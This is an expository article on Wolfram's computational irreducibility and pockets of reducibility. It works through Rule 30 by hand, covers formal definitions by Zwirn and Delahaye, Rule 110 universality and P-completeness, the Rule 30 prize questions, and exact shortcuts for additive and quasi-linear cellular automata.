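# Computational irreducibility and pockets of reducibility: how far compact descriptions of complex systems can go

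## What are computational irreducibility and pockets of reducibility?

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with substantially less computation than running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s and built much of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* around it. He holds that it applies to most processes that look complicated, including ones whose rules fit on a single line. He also holds that every irreducible process has pockets of reducibility, which are aspects of the process, or sets of starting states, for which prediction takes much less computation than running the whole process.

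Computational irreducibility contrasts with the kind of prediction that made physics successful. An astronomer can find where an idealised planet will be in ten thousand years by putting the date into a formula, which takes about as much arithmetic as finding where it will be next Tuesday. According to Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), scientists have usually assumed that anyone who knows a system's rules will eventually find a fairly easy way to predict it. Wolfram came to think this assumption is wrong for most of the world by looking at very small programs.

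### Rule 30, worked by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step all the cells change together, and each takes a new colour that depends only on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight arrangements, and a rule has to fix a new colour for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The number of a rule is simply its list of new colours, read as a binary number. For Rule 30 the list is:

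| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In binary, 00011110 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30. Now start with one black cell in an endless white row. The black cell and its two white neighbours have the arrangements 001, 010 and 100, all of which give black, so the next row is 111. In that row the arrangements from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 11001. Two more steps produce:

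```
0        1
1       111
2      11001
3     1101111
4    110010001
```

The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues just as irregularly. Wolfram reports in *A New Kind of Science* that he spent a huge amount of time looking for a procedure that would give the colour of any cell directly. He made little progress, which first led him to suspect that there might be no such procedure.

Not all rules are like this. In 1983 Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by how their behaviour looks, usually from a disordered starting row. Class 1 rules make all the cells the same. Under Rule 254, for example, a cell stays white only if it and both its neighbours are white, so black spreads until it fills the row. Class 2 rules leave separate patches that stay fixed or repeat. Under Rule 4, a black cell survives only between two white ones and no white cell ever turns black, so nothing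 changes after the first step. In class 3, which includes Rule 30, disorder spreads everywhere. In class 4, which includes Rule 110, small structures travel across a regular background and collide, and the outcome can depend on a long series of collisions.

This sorting is done by eye, but Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, tied it to a measurable quantity, the number of starting cells that affect the colour of one cell much later. That number keeps growing with time in classes 3 and 4, where information travels, but not in classes 1 and 2, where it stays in place.

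### The claim in 1985 and in 2002

The 1985 paper starts from the fact that computers are physical systems. Wolfram argued that a physicist's shortcut works when the physicist's calculation is more sophisticated than the system's own. But a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given a suitable starting state. No predictor can be more sophisticated than such a system, so "No general predictive procedure is possible." Few people would have disputed this about computers, but Wolfram also suggested that it holds for a great many ordinary physical systems, and that reducible ones may be the exception.

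He made the amount of work more definite with a small problem, which is to find the colour of one cell after *t* steps, given a rule and a finite starting pattern. Since *t* is written in digits, a question about step 1,000,000 is hardly longer than one about step 10. Under Rule 254, starting from one black cell, a cell is black after *t* steps exactly when its distance from the centre is at most *t*. Answering the question about step 1,000,000 therefore means comparing two numbers of about seven digits. For a universal automaton in the middle of an arbitrary computation, it means going through roughly a million steps. Each extra digit in *t* adds one digit to the comparison for Rule 254, but makes the universal automaton's run ten times longer.

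Wolfram uses slightly softer wording in *A New Kind of Science*, where he writes that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps" as the system itself takes. The "almost" is necessary because a table with 32 entries, one for each arrangement of five neighbouring cells, is enough to do two steps of Rule 30 at once, and a table with 128 entries is enough to do three. Such tables cut the work by a fixed factor but don't change how it grows with *t*, so they hardly count against the idea. Proving that a system is irreducible, however, requires a quantitative definition of "almost".

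### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

A universal automaton does something hard from a suitable starting state, but we can't infer from this what it does from one black cell. To cover ordinary behaviour from ordinary starting states, Wolfram relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which almost all processes that are not obviously simple amount to "computations of equivalent sophistication". He points out that this involves two claims, that there is an upper limit to how sophisticated a computation can be and that nearly everything that isn't obviously simple reaches it.

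Wolfram argues that irreducibility follows from this principle. Predicting a system means working out its behavior faster than the system itself does, which he says requires a more sophisticated computation than the one the system performs. If the principle is true, no brain, formula or computer can perform a more sophisticated computation than Rule 30 or a turbulent fluid, so none can systematically outrun them. He has a tighter argument for universal systems. A universal system can emulate any other system, including its supposed predictor, so a predictor that could always outrun it would have to be able to outrun itself.

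The argument has a gap because emulation takes time. Suppose a universal automaton needs a thousand of its own steps to imitate one step of the predictor. The predictor could then run a hundred times faster than the automaton without contradiction, because the automaton's imitation of it would still take ten times as long as the automaton's own run. Irreducibility is a claim about how quickly a system's behavior can be computed. It does not follow from the principle as worded, because "equally sophisticated" only describes what two systems can compute.

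The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture. Wolfram calls it "a bold hypothesis" and allows that part of it could be invalid. He describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, which makes it hard to say what would refute it. He also grants that even showing that a wide range of systems are universal would not be enough to establish it. The critical essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* notes that his book states the principle only in words, never formally, but excuses this because computer scientists accept the same informality in the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that ordinary computers can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can).

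The phrase "obviously simple" is probably the weakest part, since it depends on who is looking. An old method of producing random-looking numbers is to multiply the last number by a constant, divide by another constant and keep the remainder. The output looks like noise, yet the millionth number can be computed with about 25 multiplications, by using repeated squaring to find the millionth power of the multiplier. Wolfram knows of systems that look complicated but are reducible, and he strongly suspects that they are very rare. Looking at more complicated pictures will not settle this suspicion about nature.

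### Pockets of reducibility

If irreducibility is everywhere, it is puzzling that science works at all. The 1985 paper closes by conceding that some questions about irreducible systems may be answerable with less computation. By 2011 the phrase "pockets of reducibility" was familiar enough for an interviewer from *Popular Science* to use it in a question, reprinted in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (Wolfram, 2011). Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) now makes the much stronger claim that wherever there is overall irreducibility, there are also infinitely many pockets of reducibility, and that scientists mostly concentrate on these pockets.

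Rule 30 has pockets of reducibility that are easy to find, such as the left edge of the rows above. The first cell of each new row always comes from the arrangement 001, so it is black. After the first step, the second always comes from 011, so it is also black. The third comes from 110 or 111, which both give white. The fourth comes from 100 or 101, so it takes the opposite colour to the fourth cell in the row before and alternates. Anyone can therefore say that row 1,000,000 begins black, black, white, white without computing the rows in between, but this doesn't make the centre column, a million cells further in, any easier to predict.

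Wolfram's examples of pockets of reducibility range from slight to very large. In Rule 30, everything outside the growing triangle is white, a regularity he calls superficial. In Rule 110, one can skip ahead for a while wherever there are only a few well-separated structures. On a much larger scale, he argues that the molecules of a gas in a container carry out a computation that can be irreducible. An observer with limited computing power cannot follow this computation and, according to *Twenty Years Later* (Wolfram, 2022), perceives only coarse features, which behave as thermodynamics predicts.

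Wolfram suspects that theorists have tended to define their subjects in ways that exclude whatever was not simple enough to be reducible. If he is right, the long list of good formulas in science is evidence that pockets of reducibility exist and that people are good at finding them, but we can't infer from it what share of the world those pockets cover.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram says that computationally irreducible systems must contain infinitely many pockets of reducibility, and calls this a fundamental fact. The Wolfram Institute, a research body devoted to his programme, argues on its wiki that, by computational equivalence, all these systems can compute anything computable and so have access to an infinite number of patterns and regularities.

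This argument is not a proof, because its premise, the principle, is a conjecture. If we grant the premise, at least for universal systems, there are infinitely many pockets in the sense of predictable starting states. A universal automaton can run infinitely many simple programs that only repeat themselves or count, and it takes little computation to work out the futures of the starting states that encode them. But the argument doesn't apply to Rule 30 started from one black cell, which is a single run. A single run has infinitely many predictable features for a more trivial reason, since the cell ten places beyond the edge is white, as is the cell eleven places beyond it, and so on. Whether the things people want to know fall inside a pocket therefore matters much more than how many pockets there are. Wolfram says that it is not clear at the outset how significant the pockets will be.

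### Chaos, randomness, undecidability and expense

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with several older ideas, the closest of which is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows until the prediction is worthless. One example is a system that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. An error in the twentieth decimal place makes the prediction worthless after about 67 steps. But if we know the starting number exactly, we can find the result after *t* steps by writing the number in binary and deleting the first *t* digits after the point. This system is therefore both chaotic and reducible. With Rule 30, we know the starting row exactly and still have no shortcut. Wolfram makes the same distinction about three bodies moving under gravity, where he thinks the main difficulty is the intrinsic complexity of the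 paths rather than sensitivity to the starting state.

Computational irreducibility is also different from randomness in the strict sense. The earlier tosses of a fair coin don't determine the next one, whereas Rule 30 is deterministic, so two people who run it from the same row will get the same picture.

Undecidability concerns questions about an unlimited future, such as whether a certain pattern in a universal automaton will ever die out. There is no limit on how long the answer may take to appear, and no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Finding the colour of the centre cell of Rule 30 at step 1,000,000, by contrast, is a finite problem that anyone with a computer can solve. Wolfram still links undecidability to computational irreducibility, holding that questions about the ultimate fate of an irreducible system are almost inevitably undecidable.

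Finally, an irreducible process need not take much computation. Following an idealised planet minute by minute for a billion years would take some 500 trillion steps, yet its motion is reducible because a formula gives the answer at once. A thousand rows of Rule 30 take only about a million cell updates, which a laptop completes in an instant. Irreducibility depends on how the best possible method compares with simply running the process, and we normally cannot tell whether the method we have is the best. An irreducible process can also be predictable, since someone with the faster of two computers can predict what Rule 30 will do on the slower one. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a paper in the philosophy of science, defends this point in general and concludes that irreducibility cannot play the role some philosophers have given it in theories of emergence.

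### Short rule, fast prediction, few variables

People who ask for a compact description of a complex system may want any of three things, so it helps to be precise about which.

They may want a short rule, one that takes few symbols to write down. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, however long that program takes to run. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. No procedure can find the shortest program for every object, and the 1985 paper includes a closely related result, that it is undecidable in general which model is the simplest that describes a given set of data.

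Or they may want a fast prediction of a later state, or of some feature of it, that takes much less work than running the system. Or they may want a description with few variables. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet for many purposes an engineer needs only its pressure, volume and temperature.

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. If the record of coin tosses is stored in a computer's memory, any toss can be found in a single look-up, but the description is as long as the record. Three bodies moving under gravity have a short description, consisting of Newton's law and eighteen numbers that give each body's position and velocity in three dimensions. Wolfram nevertheless thinks the problem is full of irreducibility.

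Rule 30 is the clearest example of the difference between having a short rule and being able to predict quickly. Row 1,000,000 has 2,000,001 cells, but a program that prints it needs only the eight digits of the rule, one black cell, a loop and the number 1,000,000. Only that last number gets longer for later rows, so the row's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Wolfram draws the same distinction, saying that Rule 30 will always have a compressed description but would be reducible if a short computation led from that description to any feature of the pattern. Nobody knows of such a computation for the centre column, and whether anyone can prove that none exists is a separate question. There is also no known small set of numbers that would be enough to compute the column from one row to the next, though some automata do become simpler when their cells are merged into blocks.

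## Has any system been proved irreducible?

Nobody has proved any elementary cellular automaton irreducible. For Rule 30 started from one black cell, nobody has even proved that the centre column never settles into a repeating cycle. There are related proofs, some of them strong, but they apply to machines that must handle every possible input, and one of the best known depends on a conjecture.

### How much a shortcut has to save

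In a run from one black cell, row *k* has 2*k* + 1 cells inside the growing triangle, so reaching row *t* takes 3 + 5 + … + (2*t* + 1) = *t*² + 2*t* cell updates. For row 1,000,000 that is about a trillion. Computing only the centre cell of that row takes half as many updates, because cells too far to either side to affect it can be left out. With one processor per cell, the run takes *t* parallel steps, but the total number of updates stays the same.

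Every cellular automaton can be simulated with fewer rows by using a table that does several steps at once, like the two-step and three-step tables for Rule 30. A *k*-step table for Rule 30 needs one entry for each arrangement of 2*k* + 1 cells, or 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries, so a ten-step table has about two million entries and a twenty-step table has about two trillion. Once made, the ten-step table works for any number of steps *t* and requires only a tenth as many rows as simulating one step at a time.

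Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, cite a general version of this, the linear speed-up theorem. It applies to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on one or more tapes. If a Turing machine takes *f*(*n*) steps on an input *n*, then for any positive number ε, however small, another machine gets the same result in ε*f*(*n*) + *n* steps. The second machine packs many of the first one's symbols into a single larger symbol, so it processes more of them in each step.

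The saving can grow with *t*, because a longer run justifies a bigger table. With a table of about 2√*t* entries, a programmer can jump five steps at a time in a run of a million steps and ten at a time in a run of a trillion. This does little to make Rule 30 predictable, but if a definition ruled out every growing saving, no automaton would count as irreducible on a computer that can look up any table entry in one step. A substantial saving therefore has to mean something larger, such as cutting *t*² updates to *t*¹·⁵, which for a million steps is a billion instead of a trillion. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) says he knows of no method for computing the centre column of Rule 30 that gets the exponent below 2.

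### A formal definition

Wolfram's idea is that a predictor can't be faster than the process and also has to retrace it. Zwirn and Delahaye based their definition on the second condition. Requiring the predictor to pass through exactly the same states would be too strict. A program could store every row of Rule 30 with its colours swapped and swap them back only at the end. This wouldn't be a shortcut, even though the program would write none of the intermediate rows in their true colours.

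Their solution is to allow approximations. Let *E*ₙ be the row after *n* steps, and let *T*(*n*) be the time that the most efficient machine takes to write out *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on up to *E*ₙ in order. For Rule 30, *T*(*n*) grows like *n*². Now take any machine *M* that computes *E*ₙ when given *n*. It counts as an approximation of the direct simulation if two things are true:

- On its way to *E*ₙ it writes intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ₋₁ in that order.
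- A single fixed machine *P* can turn each *r*ᵢ into the true row *E*ᵢ in *F*(*i*) steps, where *F*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time the simulation spends on a row.

An automaton is irreducible, on this definition, if every machine that computes *E*ₙ for all *n* is an approximation of the direct simulation.

The definition limits how fast an irreducible automaton's rows can be computed. Suppose *M* computes them. Modify *M* so that each time it writes one of the *r*ᵢ, it pauses while *P* computes the true row and writes it down. The pauses take negligible total time compared with *T*(*n*). But the modified machine writes out every row in order, and no machine can do that faster than *T*(*n*), apart from a constant factor. So *M* cannot be substantially faster than the simulation either.

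Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, soon revised the definition by changing what counts as an approximation, after the logician Serge Grigorieff gave him a counterexample. *P* may now take time proportional to the average time per row of the fastest method of any kind. Zwirn explains that a tighter limit would not work for an automaton like Rule 30, whose rows grow with *n*, because *P* would not have time to read and write a row.

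Zwirn also calls a function strongly irreducible if retracing is necessary for every *n*, and simply irreducible if it is necessary for infinitely many *n*. The weaker definition covers sequences such as *f*(1), 1, *f*(2), 1, *f*(3), 1 and so on, where the values of an irreducible function *f* alternate with ones. Half of this sequence is trivial to predict, but it would be odd to call the whole sequence reducible.

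Another difficulty is that some functions have no fastest program to compare with. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program that solves the problem can be replaced by a much faster one. Zwirn excludes these cases as artificial and limits his definition to functions that have a fastest program.

Neither paper proves that any particular automaton or function meets the definition. The 2011 paper lists Rule 30 and Rule 110 as candidates, along with the *n*th prime, *n*! and 2ⁿ written in base 10. The last of these fails the test, which shows how unreliable intuition is here. Writing out every power of 2 up to the millionth takes about 150 billion digits. Repeated squaring reaches the millionth power, which has 301,030 digits, without computing all the earlier ones. This takes far less computation because there are fast methods for squaring long numbers.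 Number theorists can also find the *n*th prime without listing the earlier ones.

By 2013 Zwirn recognised that a machine can compute powers and factorials without going through all the earlier values. He proposed new candidates for irreducibility, including one based on Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. If all its starting patterns are listed in some order, *f*(*n*) is the number of the first *n* patterns that are still alive after *n* steps. There seems to be no way to find *f*(*n*) except by running all *n* patterns, just as there seems to be no shortcut for Rule 30. Zwirn left the proof for any of his candidates as an open problem.

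### Rule 110 and the halting problem

Rule 110 is a more promising place to look for proofs, because it is universal. Matthew Cook, who published the proof in 2004, used the small structures that travel across its background as parts of a machine called a cyclic tag system. This consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words to use in rotation. At each step the machine deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current word to the end, and if it was 0 it adds nothing. Then it moves on to the next word in the list. With the words 110 and 0 and the starting string 1, the string goes through

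1 → 110 → 100 → 00110 → 0110 → 110

and then repeats the last four steps for ever. Other lists of words behave in far more complicated ways, and Cook showed that with a suitable list a cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine.

He then built such a system out of collisions. Groups of stationary structures represent the string, and a train of moving structures arriving from the right carries the words. When the train hits the first symbol, the collision destroys that symbol and either lets the next word through or blocks it. A second train from the left turns the words that get through into new stationary symbols. The trains must never run out, so the starting row has to repeat a pattern of structures endlessly on both sides, which a single black cell on a white background does not do.

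Because Rule 110 is universal, the halting problem applies to it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. With such a procedure, someone could write a program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and then runs forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. Since Cook's method turns any program into a starting row for Rule 110, no procedure can tell for every such row whether the structure that marks the end of a computation will ever appear.

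Rule 110's universality proof establishes that something about the rule is unpredictable, but it falls well short of proving irreducibility. Wolfram points out that universality doesn't settle what happens from a particular initial condition or how long a particular result takes to compute.

Adding a time limit to Turing's argument gives a result about speed. Suppose a program takes another program's text, of length *n*, and runs that program on its own text for at most *n*² steps. If the other program finishes, the first gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within *n*² steps can agree with the first program on every input. The first program needs only slightly more than *n*² steps itself, because emulating another machine and counting its steps adds little time. This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, from which Zwirn and Delahaye derive that nobody can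 speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about (log *n*)².

That is probably the closest thing to a proved case of irreducibility, and it needs no conjecture. But it shows only that any predictor of the machine must be slow on some programs. It also requires a universal machine that emulates others with little loss of time, and Cook's version of Rule 110 does not do that. In his construction, the number of Rule 110 steps could grow exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps. A predictor could skip nearly all of those Rule 110 steps and still be no faster than the original Turing machine, so the clock argument would not rule it out.

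### Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods closed most of this gap in 2006. They found a way for Rule 110 to imitate a Turing machine in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number it imitates. They used this to classify the problem of finding a cell's colour after *t* steps from the part of the starting row that can affect it.

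Running the automaton solves this problem in about *t*² updates, so it belongs to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Neary and Woods proved that it is P-complete, which means that any other problem in P can be translated into a question about Rule 110 with little computation. If a parallel computer could answer these questions in time that grows no faster than a power of log *t*, using a number of processors that grows only polynomially, every problem in P would have a similar shortcut. Problems with such shortcuts form the class NC, and most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in it. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that Rule 110 has no such shortcut is conditional on it.

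Even if the conjecture is true, it does not rule out substantial shortcuts. A parallel method that took √*t* steps could simulate a million steps of Rule 110 in a thousand without contradicting anything Neary and Woods proved. A single-processor method that cut *t*² updates to *t*¹·⁵ would also be consistent with their results. P-completeness also concerns arbitrary starting rows, so it leaves open whether Rule 110 is easy to predict from one black cell.

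One consequence of their emulation doesn't depend on any conjecture. Suppose a question gives *t* in ordinary digits and describes the starting row briefly, by a finite middle part and the patterns that repeat on either side. Such a question can be about a computation exponentially longer than the question. If someone could always answer such questions in time polynomial in their length, they could also do every exponentially long computation in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. So Rule 110 has no general formula as quick as the one for Rule 254, though there may still be one for many particular rows.

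### The Rule 30 prizes

None of this applies to Rule 30, because nobody has proved it universal. Wolfram thinks it is, but its pattern has no obvious separate structures of the kind Cook assembled. In October 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern that grows from one black cell. He asked whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes at least on the order of *n* units of work.

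**Repetition.** The column doesn't become periodic in its first billion steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an automaton can behave irregularly for a long time and then become regular. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least a million more.

The main partial result is Erica Jen's 1986 proof that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that two neighbouring columns determine the whole pattern to their left. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, centre and right cells, the new centre cell is *n* = *p* XOR (*q* OR *r*), where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Rearranging gives *p* = *n* XOR (*q* OR *r*), so each column can be computed from the two columns to its right.

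Suppose two neighbouring columns near the centre both repeat every 50 steps from step 1,000 onwards. The column to their left must do the same, because the formula computes it from theirs, and so must every column further left. The triangle grows by one cell per step, so the column 2,000 places to the left of the centre stays white until step 2,000, when it turns black. But it has already been white for twenty full cycles between steps 1,000 and 1,999, so it would have to stay white for ever, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any period and any starting point. According to Wolfram, the argument also works for columns that are not neighbours, so at most one column can be periodic. Nobody knows how to make it work for one column alone, so the centre column could still be periodic.

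Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that no column can end up all one colour if the starting pattern is finite and has at least one black cell. This rules out the simplest kind of repetition. If a column stays white, the formula makes its left and right neighbours equal at every step. Condrey shows that, unless the row is entirely white, every other cell far enough to the left must then be black, without end, which is impossible for a finite pattern. If a column stayed black, the column on its left would have to stay white, which the first half of the argument has already excluded. Jen's work had also ruled out the permanently black case.

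Condrey's paper is a preprint, and Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 helped with the drafting, the scripts and the search for references. Condrey states that he derived and checked the proofs himself. He formalised only part of the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the main theorems have no machine-checked proof. The result leaves open whether a column can end up alternating between black and white, or repeating any longer cycle.

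**Equal numbers of black and white.** The first billion cells of the column contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The difference is 50,076, and a billion tosses of a fair coin would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. So the count gives no reason to doubt that the colours balance in the limit, but it can't prove that they do.

If a coin toss decides the colour of each starting cell, the centre cell at any later step is black with probability exactly one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a proof of this, but the proof relies on a false lemma, that XORing a fair random bit with any other bit gives a fair bit even when the two are related. If the two bits are always equal, the result is always 0. The theorem is still true, because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect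 the centre cell at step *t* always flips the centre cell at that step, so exactly half of the possible starting rows make it black. The preprint acknowledges that this does not establish anything about the row with a single black cell, which is just one of those rows.

The question of how many steps it takes to compute the *n*th cell is the closest to irreducibility, though the two are not quite the same. A method that took *n*¹·⁵ steps would be much faster than direct simulation, but it would not show that less than order *n* is possible. Wolfram's formal statement also differs from his wording. In words, he asks whether the task needs at least order *n* steps, but his formula means that no machine can do it in any fixed multiple of *n* steps. A method taking 5*n* steps would disprove the second claim but not the first.

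Known savings are modest. In the left part of Rule 30's triangle, the diagonals become periodic, and Wolfram measured the boundary of this region moving left by about 0.252 cells per step. A reader commenting on his announcement suggested skipping the periodic part. If the boundary keeps moving at that rate, this would avoid roughly 30 per cent of the updates needed to compute a centre cell, again saving only a constant factor.

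Impossibility results are even weaker. Wolfram points out that almost all known lower bounds of this kind come down to the time it takes to read the input, which here means the digits of *n*. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very fast methods that use a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the binary digits of *n*, lowest first, and then gives the colour of the *n*th cell. A tiny machine of this kind is enough for some rules with regular patterns, but the preprint shows from the first 131,072 cells of the column that Rule 30 would need at least 8,191 states. The result doesn't exclude a machine with a million states, which would still take only about twenty steps for *n* = 1,000,000.

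A proof that finding the *n*th cell requires order *n* work would also prove that the column never becomes periodic, because anyone who knew the cycle of a periodic column could find the cell by dividing *n* by the cycle's length. An imbalance between black and white would matter much less, since it would only let someone compress the column by a constant factor.

In September 2026 Condrey still described the repetition question as unresolved, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* does not answer any of the three questions. But the length of time they have stayed open is now weaker evidence that they are hard. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof two independent groups of Lean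 experts confirmed.

### What is proved, conditional and conjectured

| Claim | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A universal Turing machine allows no speed-up beyond a factor of about (log *n*)² | Proved | Concerns all programs together and machines that emulate others efficiently |
| No procedure can decide the ultimate fate of every Rule 110 starting row | Proved | Concerns unlimited time and rows with endlessly repeating sides |
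| No formula quickly predicts Rule 110 from every row with a short description | Proved | Particular rows may have one |
| Rule 110 has no parallel shortcut that takes only a power of log *t* steps | Conditional on P and NC being different | Concerns arbitrary rows and allows √*t* steps |
| No two columns of Rule 30 both become periodic | Proved | One column still could |
| No column of Rule 30 ends up all one colour | Proved in a preprint, partly formalised | Longer cycles remain open |
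| The centre column of Rule 30 never repeats, has equal shares of black and white, and costs at least order *n* per cell | Conjectured | Concerns one black cell only |
| Rule 30 is universal | Conjectured | Would not settle what happens from one black cell |
| Rule 30 and Rule 110 are irreducible in the formal sense | Conjectured | No explicit example of any kind has a proof |

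## Which cellular automata can be predicted exactly without running them?

Showing that an automaton is reducible is much easier than showing that it is irreducible, because one working shortcut is enough. Mathematicians have found exact shortcuts for quite a few automata, including some that look about as disordered as Rule 30.

### Rule 90 and the additive rules

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and its own colour makes no difference. Its new colour is therefore the XOR of its neighbours' colours. From one black cell, the first rows are:

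```
0        1
1       101
2      10001
3     1010101
4    100000001
```

This pattern is Pascal's triangle with a 1 for each odd number and a 0 for each even number and each gap. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd exactly when one of those two is odd and the other is even, which is the same rule as Rule 90. The cell *x* places to the right of the centre in row *t* corresponds to the binomial coefficient C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. If *t* + *x* is odd, the cell falls in a gap and is white.

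For *t* = 100 and *x* = 36 the coefficient is C(100, 68), which has 27 digits, but we don't have to compute it to find out whether it is odd. A nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas implies that C(*n*, *k*) is odd exactly when, in binary, *n* has a 1 in every place where *k* has a 1:

```
100    1 1 0 0 1 0 0
 68    1 0 0 0 1 0 0
```

Both of the 1s in 68 have a 1 above them, so the cell is black. Two places further right, *k* is 69, or 1000101, whose last 1 has a 0 above it, so that cell is white. Checking a cell in row 100 this way takes seven digit comparisons, instead of the 10,200 cell updates needed to reach that row. For row 1,000,000, it takes twenty comparisons instead of about a trillion updates.

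The theorem follows from a fact about squaring. Write a row as a polynomial, with a term *y*ᵏ for each odd number in Pascal's triangle, counting *k* from 0 at the left edge. Each step of Rule 90 multiplies the polynomial by 1 + *y*, after which we drop any term with an even coefficient. Since (1 + *y*)² is 1 + 2*y* + *y*², the middle term drops out and leaves 1 + *y*². Squaring again leaves 1 + *y*⁴, and so on for every power of 2. As 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, row 100 is

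(1 + *y*)¹⁰⁰ → (1 + *y*⁶⁴)(1 + *y*³²)(1 + *y*⁴).

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each number that can be made by adding some, all or none of 64, 32 and 4. These numbers include 68 but not 69. So row 100 has only eight black cells, at 28, 36, 92 and 100 places on either side of the centre. Running Rule 90 for 64 steps has the same effect as one step in which each cell's neighbours are 64 places away, so a hundred steps reduce to three, with neighbours 64, 32 and 4 places away. Cristopher Moore (1997), in *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata*, attributes this use of polynomials to a 1984 paper by Martin, Odlyzko and Wolfram.

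The method also works for any other starting row, because Rule 90 obeys superposition. Running two starting rows separately and XORing the results gives the same row as XORing the starting rows first and then running the rule. Any starting row is the XOR of rows with one black cell each, so the colour of a cell after 100 steps is the XOR of eight starting cells, which are 28, 36, 92 and 100 places away on each side. The number of starting cells involved varies with the number of steps, from 128 cells after 127 steps to two after 128 steps. In the worst case the work therefore grows like *t*, compared with *t*² for running the automaton. Moore points out that no method can do better when the answer depends on every starting cell, since it takes that long just to read them.

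A rule is additive if each new colour is the XOR of a fixed selection of the cells in the neighbourhood. Three cells allow eight selections, so eight of the 256 elementary rules are additive, including Rule 150, which XORs all three. Eight more rules do the same and then swap black and white, and they are hardly any harder to predict. Rule 30 is nearly additive, with the formula left XOR (centre OR right). Superposition fails because of the OR, which makes the effect of changing the centre cell depend on the cell to its right.

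### Fast predictions without superposition

Moore looked for automata that are not additive but can still be predicted quickly, and called them quasi-linear. He worked with automata in which each new cell depends on two cells in the row above. Any one-dimensional automaton takes this form if we treat blocks of cells as single cells.

In his simplest example, each cell is rock, scissors or paper, and each new cell takes the state of whichever parent wins. A stack algorithm finds the single cell that a row of *t* + 1 cells produces after *t* steps. It reads the row from left to right, and before putting each symbol on top of the stack, it removes symbols from the top for as long as the new one beats them. The symbol at the bottom of the final stack is the answer. With paper, rock, paper, scissors, for example, the second paper removes the rock, and then the scissors remove both papers, leaving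 scissors as the answer. Running the automaton gives the same result, through the rows paper, paper, scissors; then paper, scissors; and finally scissors. Each symbol enters the stack once and leaves it at most once, so the work grows in proportion to *t*.

Another of Moore's examples has eight states, 1, *i*, *j*, *k* and their negatives, which multiply like quaternions. Each new cell is the product of its two parents. Superposition fails because the order of multiplication matters (*ij* = *k* but *ji* = −*k*). However, changing the order can only change the sign. If we ignore the signs, the automaton behaves like two separate copies of Rule 90's addition modulo 2, which are easy to predict. We can then work out the signs from the unsigned values. The same idea works less well for the sixteen-state octonions, whose products can also change sign when the brackets move.

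| Automaton | Work on one processor | For a million steps, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rules | *t* | 1 million |
| Rock, scissors, paper | *t* | 1 million |
| Quaternions | *t* log² *t* | 400 million |
| Octonions | about *t*¹·⁵⁸ | 3 billion |
| Direct simulation | *t*² | 1 trillion |

All of these speedups grow with *t* and hold for every starting row, so they are much stronger than the constant-factor speedup from a fixed look-up table. Moore did not prove that the quaternion and octonion methods are the fastest possible.

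### Tracking the defects in Rule 18

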